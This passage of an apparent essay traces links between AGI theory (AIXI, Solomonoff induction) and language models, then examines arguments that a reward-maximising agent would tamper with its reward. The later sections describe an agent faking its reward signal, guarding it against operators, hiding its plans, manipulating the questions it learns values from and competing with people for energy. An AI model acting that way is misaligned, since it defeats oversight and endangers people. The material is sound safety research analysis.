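Doubts persisted long after GPT-3. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society for AI research, published a report on the future of the field. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The limits the panel discussed included long-term planning, generalising beyond the training data, memory, causal reasoning, dealing with the physical world, and *continual learning*, the ability to keep acquiring knowledge and skills after training.

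Some of these limits look much less serious at the end of 2026. It is hard to argue that a system that settles a decades-old open problem cannot go beyond its training data, at least in mathematics. On planning, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. But programming and mathematics are again the favourable cases, and neither result shows how well a robot would cope in an unfamiliar kitchen.

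Continual learning, by contrast, is difficult because of how developers build the models. Training sets a model's weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. A model can use whatever is in its current input, such as a manual or a record of earlier work, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Developers could keep training the model on each user's data, but training on new material tends to damage what the model has already learned. Researchers have known this problem as *catastrophic forgetting* since the 1980s. It is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

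The usual remedy is to give the model notes to consult. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning, which suggests that this kind of remedy can be very effective for tasks that last hours. It is less clear that notes are enough for a job that takes a person years to learn, such as surgery, where much of the skill is difficult to write down.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, is among those who think something more basic is missing. In *Foom & Doom 1* he disagrees with researchers who expect language models to scale to superintelligence, and expects it to come instead from a different paradigm, which he calls "brain-like AGI". The disagreement is considerable and affects how much warning people would get. But in his other writing Byrnes describes the brain as running a form of reinforcement learning with a learned model of the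 world, so that paradigm would be machine learning as well. The AAAI survey question was likewise about scaling up current approaches, so a respondent could doubt that larger language models will ever become AGI and still expect people to reach it with a learning algorithm nobody has found yet.

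## How far AGI theory and machine learning overlap in people and in mathematics

The 2012 case for a large difference in risk also relied on the assumption that machine learning shares little with AGI theory. Most machine learning researchers at the time had probably never read about AIXI, and building a spam filter didn't require it. But several of the few people who studied AIXI were already moving into machine learning, and the mathematics of the two fields was closer than either side of the LessWrong exchange suggested.

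### People who worked in both fields

Shane Legg, one of the main AGI theorists and the person who suggested the name AGI, is the clearest example of the overlap. He wrote his master's thesis on Solomonoff induction in 1996, worked at Ben Goertzel's startup Webmind, and then did a doctorate under Hutter. MIRI, then named the Singularity Institute, gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral work. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg had been helping to run a machine learning company for two years when the LessWrong commenter wrote in August 2012 that the fields hardly overlapped.

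Joel Veness, lead author on the AIXI approximation that played Pac-Man, made a similar move. He helped to build the Arcade Learning Environment, software that turns Atari games into tests for learning programs. A paper describing it appeared in July 2012, a month before the LessWrong exchange. DeepMind trained its Atari agent on it, and Veness co-wrote the 2015 *Nature* paper about the agent. David Silver, who also co-wrote the AIXI approximation paper, worked on the Atari agent and later led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects.

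Jan Leike, who showed with Hutter that a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI, finished his doctorate under Hutter and joined DeepMind. In 2017 he, Legg and several researchers at OpenAI published a method for training an agent on human judgements. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A network learns a reward that fits their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Developers have since used versions of this method to turn language models into assistants. Leike later led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024. Hutter now works at both Google DeepMind and the Australian National University.

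The people who work in both fields make up a large part of AGI theory, which never had more than a few dozen active researchers, but a tiny part of machine learning. A commenter who looked at machine learning as a whole could reasonably have missed them.

### Whether the theory produced the practical advances

Researchers can change fields without taking their methods with them. DeepMind's Atari agent combined Q-learning, a rule from 1989, with image-recognition networks and a technique for replaying stored experience, all older than AIXI. Leike and his co-authors converted comparisons into rewards with a statistical formula from the 1950s. Neither project required a mixture over all programs, and researchers who had never read Hutter could have done both.

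AGI theory's borrowing from machine learning is easier to document than the reverse. The AIXI approximation uses a search method from computer Go, the subject of Silver's doctoral thesis, and a predictor from data compression.

AGI theory may still have influenced what researchers tried. Legg had believed for years that one agent could in principle learn any computable task, and that belief gives a researcher a reason to test a single program on 49 games instead of perfecting it on one. But Hassabis had come to general learning through neuroscience and game design, so DeepMind might well have done the same experiments without AIXI. Genewein and colleagues concede that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. Their group includes Legg and Hutter, who had more reason than most to claim the credit, which makes the concession more credible.

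### Prediction as compression

The mathematical link, through data compression, is stronger. A compressor saves space by giving short codes to likely data and long codes to unlikely data. *Arithmetic coding*, a method from the 1970s, does this almost perfectly with any model that outputs probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the first letter of a message a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/2. The encoder starts with all the numbers from 0 to 1. It keeps the half that stands for the first letter, then the quarter of that half that stands for the second, then half of what is left. The final range is 1/16 wide. A decoder with the same model can recover the message from a number in that range, and it takes about four binary digits to specify one, because −log₂(1/16) = 4. For a message of any length, the code is within about two bits of

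−log₂ *p*₁ − log₂ *p*₂ − … − log₂ *p*ₙ

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the letter that actually came next. This is the training penalty of a language model, measured in bits. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, therefore describe the standard way of training language models as maximising compression.

A compressor can also be converted into a predictor. If adding an "e" makes a compressed file 3 bits longer and adding a "q" makes it 8 bits longer, the resulting predictor gives "e" 2⁵ = 32 times the probability of "q".

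Solomonoff induction is the ideal compressor in this sense. The argument that bounds its prediction errors also bounds the length of its code. For any file *x* and any computable predictor *q*, its mixture *S* satisfies

−log₂ *S*(*x*) ≤ −log₂ *q*(*x*) + ℓ(*q*)

The mixture's code is therefore at most the length of *q* longer than the code from *q*. However good a compressor is, if its program takes up one megabyte, Solomonoff induction would compress every file to a size at most one megabyte larger than the compressor's output, even if the original file was a terabyte long.

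Hutter thought the link between compression and intelligence important enough to launch a prize in 2006 for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. Contestants must include their decompression program in the total size, because otherwise they could store the whole extract in the program and submit an empty file.

Delétang and colleagues, a DeepMind group that included Hutter and Veness, tested how well language models compress data they had not been designed for. They used a gigabyte of small grey image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, and split both into 2,048-byte pieces for the models. The percentages below give the compressed size relative to the original. For the conventional compressors, they are the better of the results on whole and split data.

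| Compressor | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| gzip (general-purpose) | 68.6% | 36.4% |
| PNG (designed for images) | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (designed for audio) | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Small network trained only on Wikipedia | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 43.4% | 16.4% |

Although Chinchilla was trained mainly on text, it compressed images better than PNG and sound better than FLAC. The small network, also trained on text, more than doubled the size of both, so the ability requires a large model and a wide range of text, not just training on text.

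These figures leave out the size of the models. Llama 2's parameters take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size, but the total with the parameters is about 14 times the original, far too large to win Hutter's prize. Model size matters for the comparison with Solomonoff induction, which weights each program by its length. Delétang and colleagues mention a more favourable way of counting, in which the sender and receiver each train the same network from scratch as the data arrives, so that only the short training program counts towards the total. They considered that this would take too much computation with such large models.

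### Networks trained on random programs

Compression explains what a perfect predictor would achieve, but not why a neural network should come to resemble a mixture over hypotheses. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a network trains on millions of unlabeled sequences of coin flips, half from fair coins and half from coins that land heads 90% of the time. Among the sequences that begin with heads, 75.7% continue with heads, so the network minimizes its average penalty by giving heads a probability of 0.757 after one head. Bayes' rule, applied to the two kinds of coin, gives the same number. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because it describes the statistics of the training data.

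Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replaced the coins with computer programs. They ran random bits as programs on a universal machine and trained networks on the output. A program of ℓ bits turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ), which is Solomonoff's weight for it, so a network that learned this data perfectly would be a Solomonoff predictor. In practice they had to limit the programs' length, running time and output. They also found a sampling method that produced 137 times as many interesting programs, and proved that the mixture can remain universal under such a change in sampling.

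Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on the output of random programs could use what they had learned on other tasks. In a simpler test, with sources for which context-tree weighting is the best possible predictor, the largest networks matched it. These results are encouraging for short strings of symbols, but they do not show that a language model trained on web pages would also come close to the best possible predictor, because the text of web pages does not come from a universal machine fed random bits.

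The accompanying proof is also less informative than it sounds, because it depends on the assumptions that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and say that, given them, the conclusion follows "tautologically". A large enough table of how often each string occurred would converge to the same ideal.

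Real networks only approximate Solomonoff induction, and Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that a good approximation on average guarantees little in any particular case. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a billion, and one unusual environment always begins that way. After that opening, a predictor could give 50/50 odds for each of the next million bits. Those forecasts would be useless in the unusual environment, but they would raise the average loss by at most a thousandth of a bit, because each adds at most one bit of loss and only in one sequence in a billion.

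More generally, if a predictor's average penalty is η bits above the ideal, its extra error is only about η when averaged over all environments, but can be as large as about η/*w* in an environment with prior weight *w*. Li and Teng suggest that this gap helps explain why models with excellent benchmark scores can fail badly on rare tasks. It also gives developers a reason to add artificial examples of rare tasks that matter.

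Another line of research looks for Bayesian averaging inside the transformer. A transformer's *attention* step compares the current position in the text with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and takes a weighted average of the information stored there. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out conditions under which those weights equal the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give. Even then, averaging may discard information needed for the next prediction. If two equally likely sources hold the values −1 and +1, their average is 0, the same as for a single source holding 0. The resemblance to Solomonoff's mixture over programs is also fairly distant, because the hypotheses here are positions in a text.

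### Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Wan and Mei (2025) argue in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* that ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. They turn a trained model into a family of programs, each containing a compressed code for a text *x*, the number of steps needed to decode it, and a random seed for generating a continuation. They then sum 2^(−ℓ) over all the programs for *x*, where ℓ is the length of each program.

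The total cannot exceed Solomonoff's weight for *x*, which counts every program that produces *x*, including the programs in this total. As training lowers the model's penalty, the compressed code gets shorter and the total rises towards Solomonoff's weight. Wan and Mei also derive next-word probabilities from these totals and find that they roughly match the model's own probabilities for long texts.

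This argument has two weak points. The total is a lower bound on Solomonoff's weight, and it can rise a long way while staying far below that weight. If it rises from a thousandth of the weight to a hundredth, the other programs still account for 99%. Wan and Mei's second result needs the two quantities to be close, which a later version of their paper states as an assumption.

The other problem is that they build the model's parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters add nothing to the length of any program. This is mathematically valid, since a machine with a language model inside it can still run any program. But a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes, so the usual guarantee that the choice of machine hardly matters allows program lengths to differ by about that much. On such a machine, the simplest hypotheses are the ones to which the model already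 assigns high probability.

Wan and Mei use the theory to recommend giving a model the worked examples on which it was least confident. This improved how well models, especially smaller ones, sorted spam, emotions and news stories. However, machine learning researchers have chosen training examples in much the same way since the 1990s, so the success is only weak evidence for the theory.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim take the opposite view in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). They point out that a model with unlimited capacity minimises its penalty by reproducing the distribution of its training data. Nothing in the penalty favours short programs, so if a network favours them, the preference must come from the data, the network's design or something else in the training. Zenil and colleagues do not deny that a network could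 learn such a procedure, and they accept Wan and Mei's construction as a valid lower bound. The theoretical disagreement is therefore smaller than the two titles suggest, and is mainly about whether a rising lower bound should be called an approximation.

### A test on 26 models

Zenil and colleagues also tried to measure the difference. Nobody can compute Solomonoff's mixture, so they defined a class of 177,591 programs small enough to handle completely. Each program produces an endless string of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat a single digit or a short block, and others calculate each digit from the previous one or two. A program's length in bits depends on how much somebody would have to specify:

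| Program | Length | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat "1" for ever | 3.58 bits | 117,000 |
| Repeat "01" | 6.17 bits | about 20,000 |
| Calculate each digit from the last one | 9.34 bits | about 2,200 |
| Calculate each digit from the last two | 20.43 bits | 1 |

They compared the models with a simple predictor, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which counts how often each digit has appeared and ignores the order. Veness and colleagues used a two-symbol version of the same rule inside their context trees. If a mixture includes the KT code with a weight of 0.10, it gives every string at least a tenth of the probability that the KT code does. Its total penalty is therefore at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits higher than the KT code's, however long the string. A Solomonoff predictor has the same kind of guarantee against every computable predictor, though the number of bits varies.

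The 26 *checkpoints*, or saved versions of models, came from five families and had between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters. Zenil and colleagues gave each one strings of digits and recorded its probabilities for the next digit. After 24 digits of each checkpoint's worst string, the best checkpoint was 4.5 bits behind the KT code, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128. Treating the three possible digits as equally likely takes only 1.58 bits per digit, so the worst checkpoint must have repeatedly given very low probabilities to the digit that came next.

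None of the checkpoints stayed within 3.32 bits, but that figure depends on the weight of 0.10, which Zenil and colleagues chose. Whether the deficit stops growing is more important. They followed six checkpoints to 256 digits. In the three closest to the bound, the deficit levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would in a mixture that gave the KT code a smaller weight. In the other three, it kept growing. So three of the six models behaved as if they had a guarantee, at least over 256 digits.

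Zenil and colleagues also rejected the hypothesis that the model was using any mixture of the 177,591 programs in 80 of 91 combinations of checkpoint and test design. This result is less damning than it sounds, because each program produces one definite string. A model fails the test if it gives some probability to any other continuation, as a model of human writing should.

The results also depended on how the testers presented the digits. In one model family, larger models seemed to follow the preference for short programs more closely, but much of this trend disappeared when the testers put a space after each digit. The testers also discarded any probability a model assigned to anything other than the three digits, up to 83% of the total for one checkpoint. They therefore limit their conclusion to this class of programs and this way of presenting the digits.

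The comparison itself also has a problem. Genewein and colleagues argue that a trained model should be compared with an ideal agent that has seen the same training data. A Solomonoff predictor that had read the internet would have changed its original weights too, before it saw a row of digits. It would take into account dates, telephone numbers and everything else that rows of digits usually mean, which the 3.32-bit standard does not allow for. But extra knowledge does not justify a deficit that keeps growing on a string that is clearly not a telephone number, so the three checkpoints that never levelled off are still good evidence for Zenil and colleagues.

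Zenil and colleagues have a stake in the answer, because they have ties to a company, Oxford Immune Algorithmics, and the remedy they propose, an explicit search through programs, relies on methods that Zenil helped to invent. The DeepMind researchers who defend the link to Solomonoff have a stake too, since several of them built their careers on his theory. In a separate experiment, Zenil and colleagues gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 strings and had them predict the next 64. A small transformer trained on those 16 bits got 54% right, hardly better than guessing. A mixture that gave shorter programs more weight got 65%, and one that weighted all compatible programs equally got 75%. Searching through programs clearly helped, but there was no benefit from preferring short ones, as Solomonoff's theory does.

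The measurements leave the question open for the strongest current systems. The largest checkpoint measured had 35 billion parameters, and Zenil and colleagues cite Fable and Astra as examples of frontier systems that also use symbolic methods and are no longer purely statistical language models.

### Training on many documents

Researchers in both fields compare a language model with an ideal that predicts one long sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* objects that Solomonoff induction has no natural way to represent a collection of separate documents, which is what developers train models on. Joining the documents end to end adds information that was not in any of them. For example, if they were in alphabetical order, the predictor would learn the sorting rule along with the contents.

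The paper's alternative treats the documents as independent samples from an unknown source, which is reasonable if their order does not matter. Its upper level holds a weight for every universal machine, each of which assigns its own probabilities to possible documents. After each document, the predictor multiplies each machine's weight by the probability it gave the document. The lower level then uses the updated mixture to predict the next document symbol by symbol. The paper proves that the total extra error over a whole dataset is no greater than the complexity of the true source, so the average extra error per document shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

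This makes Wan and Mei's decision to build the parameters into the machine easier to defend. If training is a way of finding a suitable machine, then it makes sense to start predicting with a machine that already contains the trained model. The work of finding that machine is part of training, and any comparison of the whole process with the ideal still has to include it.

### From a predictor to an agent

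AIXI chooses actions as well as making predictions. Genewein and colleagues describe how the ability to choose actions might be added to a language model. They treat pretraining a very large model on data from the whole internet as a limited form of universal compression, which improves with scale. They then cite work from 2023 and 2026 showing that an agent like AIXI can in principle rely mostly on its predictor. The remaining step is to add explicit planning, for example by giving the model more computing time to search through possible courses of action before it answers.

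Current AI agents look something like this, since developers train a pretrained model further on rewards and add software that lets it plan and act. But Genewein and colleagues say it is still an open question how closely such agents match the ideal, and whether reward training teaches models to plan internally. They list continual learning, very long inputs and reliable planning as current weaknesses, and they call the theoretical case for the route incomplete and inconclusive.

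Records of other people's actions can be a poor guide to choosing one's own. Suppose a drug works, but a hospital's records show that patients who received it died more often, because doctors gave it only to the sickest. A model trained on the records would correctly predict more deaths among patients who received the drug. An agent that used the same prediction to choose treatments would wrongly reject the drug. AIXI avoids this mistake in its own experience, because its history records which actions it chose, but a model that learns from other people's records lacks that advantage.

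### Ancestry, analogy or a shared limit

Language models and Solomonoff's work both go back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, in which −log₂ *p* is the ideal code length for an outcome of probability *p*. By 1951 Shannon was measuring the predictability of English by asking people to guess the next letter. Later researchers developed language models largely for speech recognition and translation, and they did not need Solomonoff's mixture over all programs. The history therefore does not support the idea that language models descend from his work.

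However, the link is more than an analogy. If a learner has enough capacity, enough suitable data and a training method that finds the best solution, it converges to Solomonoff's predictor. The two fields therefore share a limit, but no real system can reach it, and it gives no reason to prefer a neural network to a gigantic table of counts.

The 2012 premise was thus mostly right about working methods, but wrong that the two fields are unrelated. Machine learning researchers who make one model predict ever more kinds of data are moving towards something that AGI theorists had already defined. But not everything true of AIXI is true of a language model. AIXI chooses actions to maximise a reward, and text prediction includes nothing equivalent until developers add it. Even as a predictor, a model that is close to the ideal on average may be very far from it in situations that were rare in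 its training data.

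## Why a universal reward maximiser would be unfriendly

The 2012 case for a large difference in risk assumes that a general agent like AIXI would be unfriendly unless its builders found a way to prevent it. One obvious way is to reward the agent only when it does what people want. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would probably defeat this plan, even if its operators never gave a reward by mistake.

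### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In an article for The Decoder, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument by imagining a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always accurate, so the operators can already measure what they want. A camera points at the display, and the agent receives the number in the image as its reward.

Suppose the box usually shows about 0.6. The agent has to work out whether its reward depends on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera. While nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly. Bayes' rule then multiplies their weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same however long the agent watches.

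The agent can find out by holding a sheet of paper with "1" written on it in front of the lens. The box still shows 0.6, but the agent receives a reward of 1, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. No other result was possible, because the reward reaches the agent only through the camera. More generally, Cohen and colleagues write that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied its operators, and "no observation can refute that".

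Whether the agent runs the experiment depends on what it could gain. Suppose it has 1,000 cycles left. If the box hypothesis is true, the agent loses one cycle's reward, 0.6, by stopping work to hold up the paper. If the camera hypothesis is true, it gains 0.4 in every cycle from the paper, or 400 in total. The test is then worthwhile if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%. The threshold is a thousand times lower with a million cycles left, but 60% with only one.

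### Guarding the camera

An agent that simply left the paper in place would be useless but harmless. But somebody might take the paper down. Suppose that in each cycle there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something permanently ends the supply of 1s. Over 1,000 cycles, the agent can expect a total reward of about 632. If it reduces the chance to one in a million, it can expect about 999.5.

The operators are one source of risk, since they will want to remove the paper when they notice it. Cohen and Hutter also mention asteroids and cosmic rays. More energy can always reduce such risks a little further, so they expect the agent to compete with people for "every joule of usable energy on Earth". If it won, people would not survive. An agent whose only goal is to keep the number 1 in a camera's view would then be unfriendly in the 2012 sense.

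*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument using the example of a grizzly bear trained with fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep performing. An AI in the same position would have a reason to hide its plans from its operators, who might otherwise intervene. It might also try to control much of the economy to secure electricity and spare parts.

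Protecting the camera would not be enough to prevent this. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that an agent could instead change the program that converts its observations into a reward. If people train that program with their feedback, the agent could also interfere with the feedback.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions, and some are much safer than others.

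The argument depends on the assumption that a sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment. AIXI meets this condition by definition, because it considers every program. Any reader of the example can think of the camera hypothesis, so an agent that outperforms people across most kinds of work should think of it too. It is more doubtful whether the agent will be trying to explain and increase its reward at all, which is a separate question for trained networks.

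They also assume that the agent understands what it could gain and lose by learning, and acts rationally on that. AIXI does so because of how it plans, but designers can deliberately build an agent that doesn't. A *quantiliser*, for example, picks at random from, say, the best 1% of the actions that a person might plausibly take, rather than looking for the best possible action. Few of those actions involve seizing a camera. Cohen worries that this design would also limit how capable the agent could be.

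A more vulnerable assumption is that the agent does not start out with a strong bias against the camera hypothesis. If the camera hypothesis takes ten more bits to describe than the box hypothesis, Solomonoff's weighting gives it a probability of about 0.1%, and the agent with 1,000 cycles left would not test it, though the agent with a million would. For a program that has only seen chess positions, the difference could be far more than ten bits, since "the world is a chessboard" is much simpler than a description of Earth with a computer on it that simulates chess. Cohen accepts that such a program may well ignore the computer. But an agent that runs a company has to model offices, computers and people anyway, so the camera hypothesis adds little to its model.

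*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that dogmatic priors can ruin AIXI's performance, but here a similar bias could help the operators. A strong enough bias towards the box would keep AIXI working honestly forever, unless an accident, such as a fly landing on the lens, gave it the same evidence as the experiment.

The test must also require the agent to give up little reward. Operators could try to make it lose more, perhaps by switching it off at the first sign of interference, so that a failed test would end all its future reward. But they would have to block every test that sacrifices little reward, including those that only the agent has thought of.

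Cohen and colleagues further assume that an agent with a rich enough range of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out, including secure control of the reward. This generalisation is bold and would be hard to test, and many things that no theory forbids remain impractical.

Cohen and Hutter have themselves designed an exception, with Vellambi. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a variant of AIXI that shares a sealed room with its operator during each episode. It maximises only the reward within the episode, and opening the door ends the episode, so power over the outside world cannot increase its reward. The paper shows that the agent learns to do at least as well as a human mentor while consulting the mentor less and less. A universal agent therefore need not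 be unfriendly, provided that the room stays sealed and the builders accept such a restricted machine.

The remaining assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any winnable contest. This is almost true by definition, but nobody knows how capable an agent would have to be to beat a whole society that already controls the power stations. Below that level, the agent may do better by keeping its paper in place than by starting a fight it could lose. Cohen makes no claim about an agent that is only as clever as Einstein.

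### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau examined AIXI-like agents that could change their own inputs. A *delusion box* sits between the world and the agent's senses, and with each action the agent can send it a program that alters the next observation.

Let *P* be the probability that the agent gives to having such a device, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the device is worth at least *P* per cycle, because it can set the reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), because the reward never exceeds 1 even in a world without the device. The agent will therefore use the device, at the latest, when

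*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

With an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. The true threshold is probably much lower, because the calculation assumes that honest work in a world without the device would always earn the full reward.

Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of agent:

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the delusion box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward | Sets its reward to 1 |
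| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Avoids constant use of it |

Laurent Orseau explains the exception in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). A knowledge-seeking agent cannot fake new knowledge the way an agent can fake a reward, because it already knows whatever it would write down for itself to read. The 2011 version could still mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever, a defect that Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Hutter were correcting in a later design. Seeking knowledge does not make an agent friendly, since one that wanted only to learn about people might be willing to experiment on them.

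Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In their simplest case, the code is either the original or a "simpleton" that always receives 0. The original can always get 1 from the delusion box, so the agent's reward is 1 exactly when its code is intact, and maximising reward is the same as surviving. This supports the claim that an agent would guard its camera. However, the equivalence holds only for an agent that already knows its environment, and Ring and Orseau describe their results as statements and arguments rather than theorems and proofs.

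Their result also weakens a reassurance in Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI. In a passage that Hibbard (2014) also cites, Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward. But he thought AIXI would probably not tamper with its own reward signal because doing so would harm its long-term survival, which is the same reason most people avoid hard drugs. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent replaces only the reward and still sees everything else. Unlike a drug user, it "does not lose its capacity to reason", so it can fake its reward and still protect its survival.

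Hutter's own position was disputed on LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written that Hutter came to accept, after discussions with Yudkowsky's institute, that AIXI would kill its users and seize its reward button. Hutter denied ever saying so and called these mainly open questions, and Yudkowsky conceded that he might have misremembered. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, published the same year (2012), is consistent with his denial. It lists whether AIXI would manipulate or threaten its teachers among questions it describes as mostly open. Hutter also called AIXI's behaviour in human society "essentially unexplored terrain". Ten years later he co-wrote the argument about reward. Orseau was blunter in a comment on his 2013 interview, writing that an agent that people could no longer threaten or force "will only consider us as tools".

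### Value learners

Daniel Dewey proposed a different kind of agent in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He argued that a reward maximiser's goal does not match human goals, and that the agent should instead be uncertain about what is valuable and learn it from evidence. His *value learner* has a set of possible utility functions, each of which scores how good a history is, and a rule for updating their probabilities. It chooses the action that maximises

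Σ{*h*} P(*h*) Σ{*U*} P(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*)

Here *h* ranges over the histories that could follow the action, P(*h*) is the probability of each, and P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the right utility function given that history.

Suppose the agent with the camera is unsure whether its operators care more about clean rivers or cheap food. Holding up the paper would neither clean the rivers nor make food cheaper, so it doesn't help in either case. The agent now treats the number in front of the camera only as evidence, and it knows that it forged that number.

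However, the formula has the weakness that the agent may try to influence what it learns. *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent judges each future by the probabilities that would hold if that future came about. Suppose it could score 0.9 if the operators want cheap food but only 0.3 if they want clean rivers, and it thinks the two equally likely. If it asks a neutral question and acts on the answer, it expects 0.6. If it asks a loaded question that produces the answer "cheap food" 95% of the time, and its rule takes answers at face value, it expects 0.87.

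Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, found a full solution to this problem for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. Roughly, whatever the agent does, its present probabilities must equal the average of the later probabilities it expects, so it gains nothing by asking a loaded question. But Armstrong thought this might be too restrictive, and no general agents with the required features were yet known.

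Dewey's proposal also leaves the designers to specify what counts as evidence about human values, which is their hardest job. Reinforcement learning was attractive because it seemed to let them avoid that. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining utility in terms of the agent's learned model of the world. If the agent covered its camera, the rivers in its model would then still be as dirty as before. But the designers would have to specify how to identify the right objects in a model that the agent has not yet learned.

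### Objections

The six assumptions require an agent that forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, plans far ahead and learns its goal from a signal. They do not require it to weigh every program, as AIXI does using Solomonoff's mixture. If they did, the argument would have no practical importance, because nobody can build AIXI. The argument is somewhat less rigorous for such agents than for AIXI, since several of the assumptions are stated only as "likely" or "probably" true.

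Another objection is that an agent in control of its reward might stop acting. One LessWrong commenter listed three things it could do after seizing its reward button: keep pressing it, fly away to somewhere with plenty of solar power, or kill everyone who might switch it off. The commenter expected AIXI to keep pressing until its electricity ran out, because every plan that includes pressing the button leads to the same maximum reward. That is true for a single cycle, but over a long future an agent can expect more reward if it protects itself. In the camera example, the unguarded agent expects a total reward of 632 and the guarded one 999.5. An agent with a very short horizon, or with a limit on its total reward, might still stop. Escape could also be safer than war for a long-lived agent, so it has a reason to secure its reward but would not necessarily choose violence.

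AIXI might also destroy itself by accident, because its formula treats its computation as happening outside the world. Orseau replies that such an agent can still predict that an anvil falling on its body would destroy its sensors and end its rewards. This gives AIXI a reason to protect its sensors, but not clearly its processor, so AIXI itself might still destroy its processor by accident. That possibility is only slightly reassuring, because the agent could do great harm first, and developers would have a commercial reason to fix a design that kept wrecking its hardware.

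The forum's members argued longest about the small approximations of AIXI that had learned Pac-Man and poker. One commenter claimed that anybody could already download an inefficient, subhuman AGI, and that making it superhuman would take only a planet's worth of computing power. A sceptic replied that a short program could also resurrect the dead by looping through every possible brain, but nobody would say that only the engineering remained. The commenter's allies answered that AIXI had at least turned a vague problem about intelligence into a measurable one about prediction.

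The sceptic was right about the existing programs. The Pac-Man agent could observe nothing about the computer that ran the game, so it had no realistic way to discover where its rewards came from. Its harmless behaviour is therefore not evidence that a much more capable agent would be harmless. The argument implies that weak agents will cause no trouble, so experiments with them cannot refute it or do much to confirm it.

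### A conditional conclusion

The argument gives strong reason to think that a very capable agent would be dangerous if it planned over the long term, learned a model of the real world and took its goal from a reward signal. *Michael Cohen*, a profile published by the AI-safety nonprofit LawZero, describes the finding as "subject to several assumptions" and reports that Cohen now mostly looks for designs that violate those assumptions, with some success.

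This bears only on how likely a highly capable AI is to be unfriendly. The mathematics of AIXI does not give the other factor in P(uFAI), the probability that research produces such an AI at all. Cohen tried to estimate the overall risk, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. Using deliberately optimistic figures, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. Of the remaining 61%, he attributed 48 percentage points to people preventing the deployment of dangerous agents, and only 10 to the agents people built always violating at least one of the six assumptions.

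## How trained systems come to pursue unintended goals

If Cohen and colleagues are right, AIXI would seize control of its reward because the formula that chooses its actions adds up expected rewards. A trained neural network contains no such formula. The training procedure uses the reward to adjust the network's weights, and a developer can delete the reward program afterwards without changing what the network does. Nobody writes down the network's goal, and training only makes whatever behaviour scored well more likely.

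### Several goals with the same score

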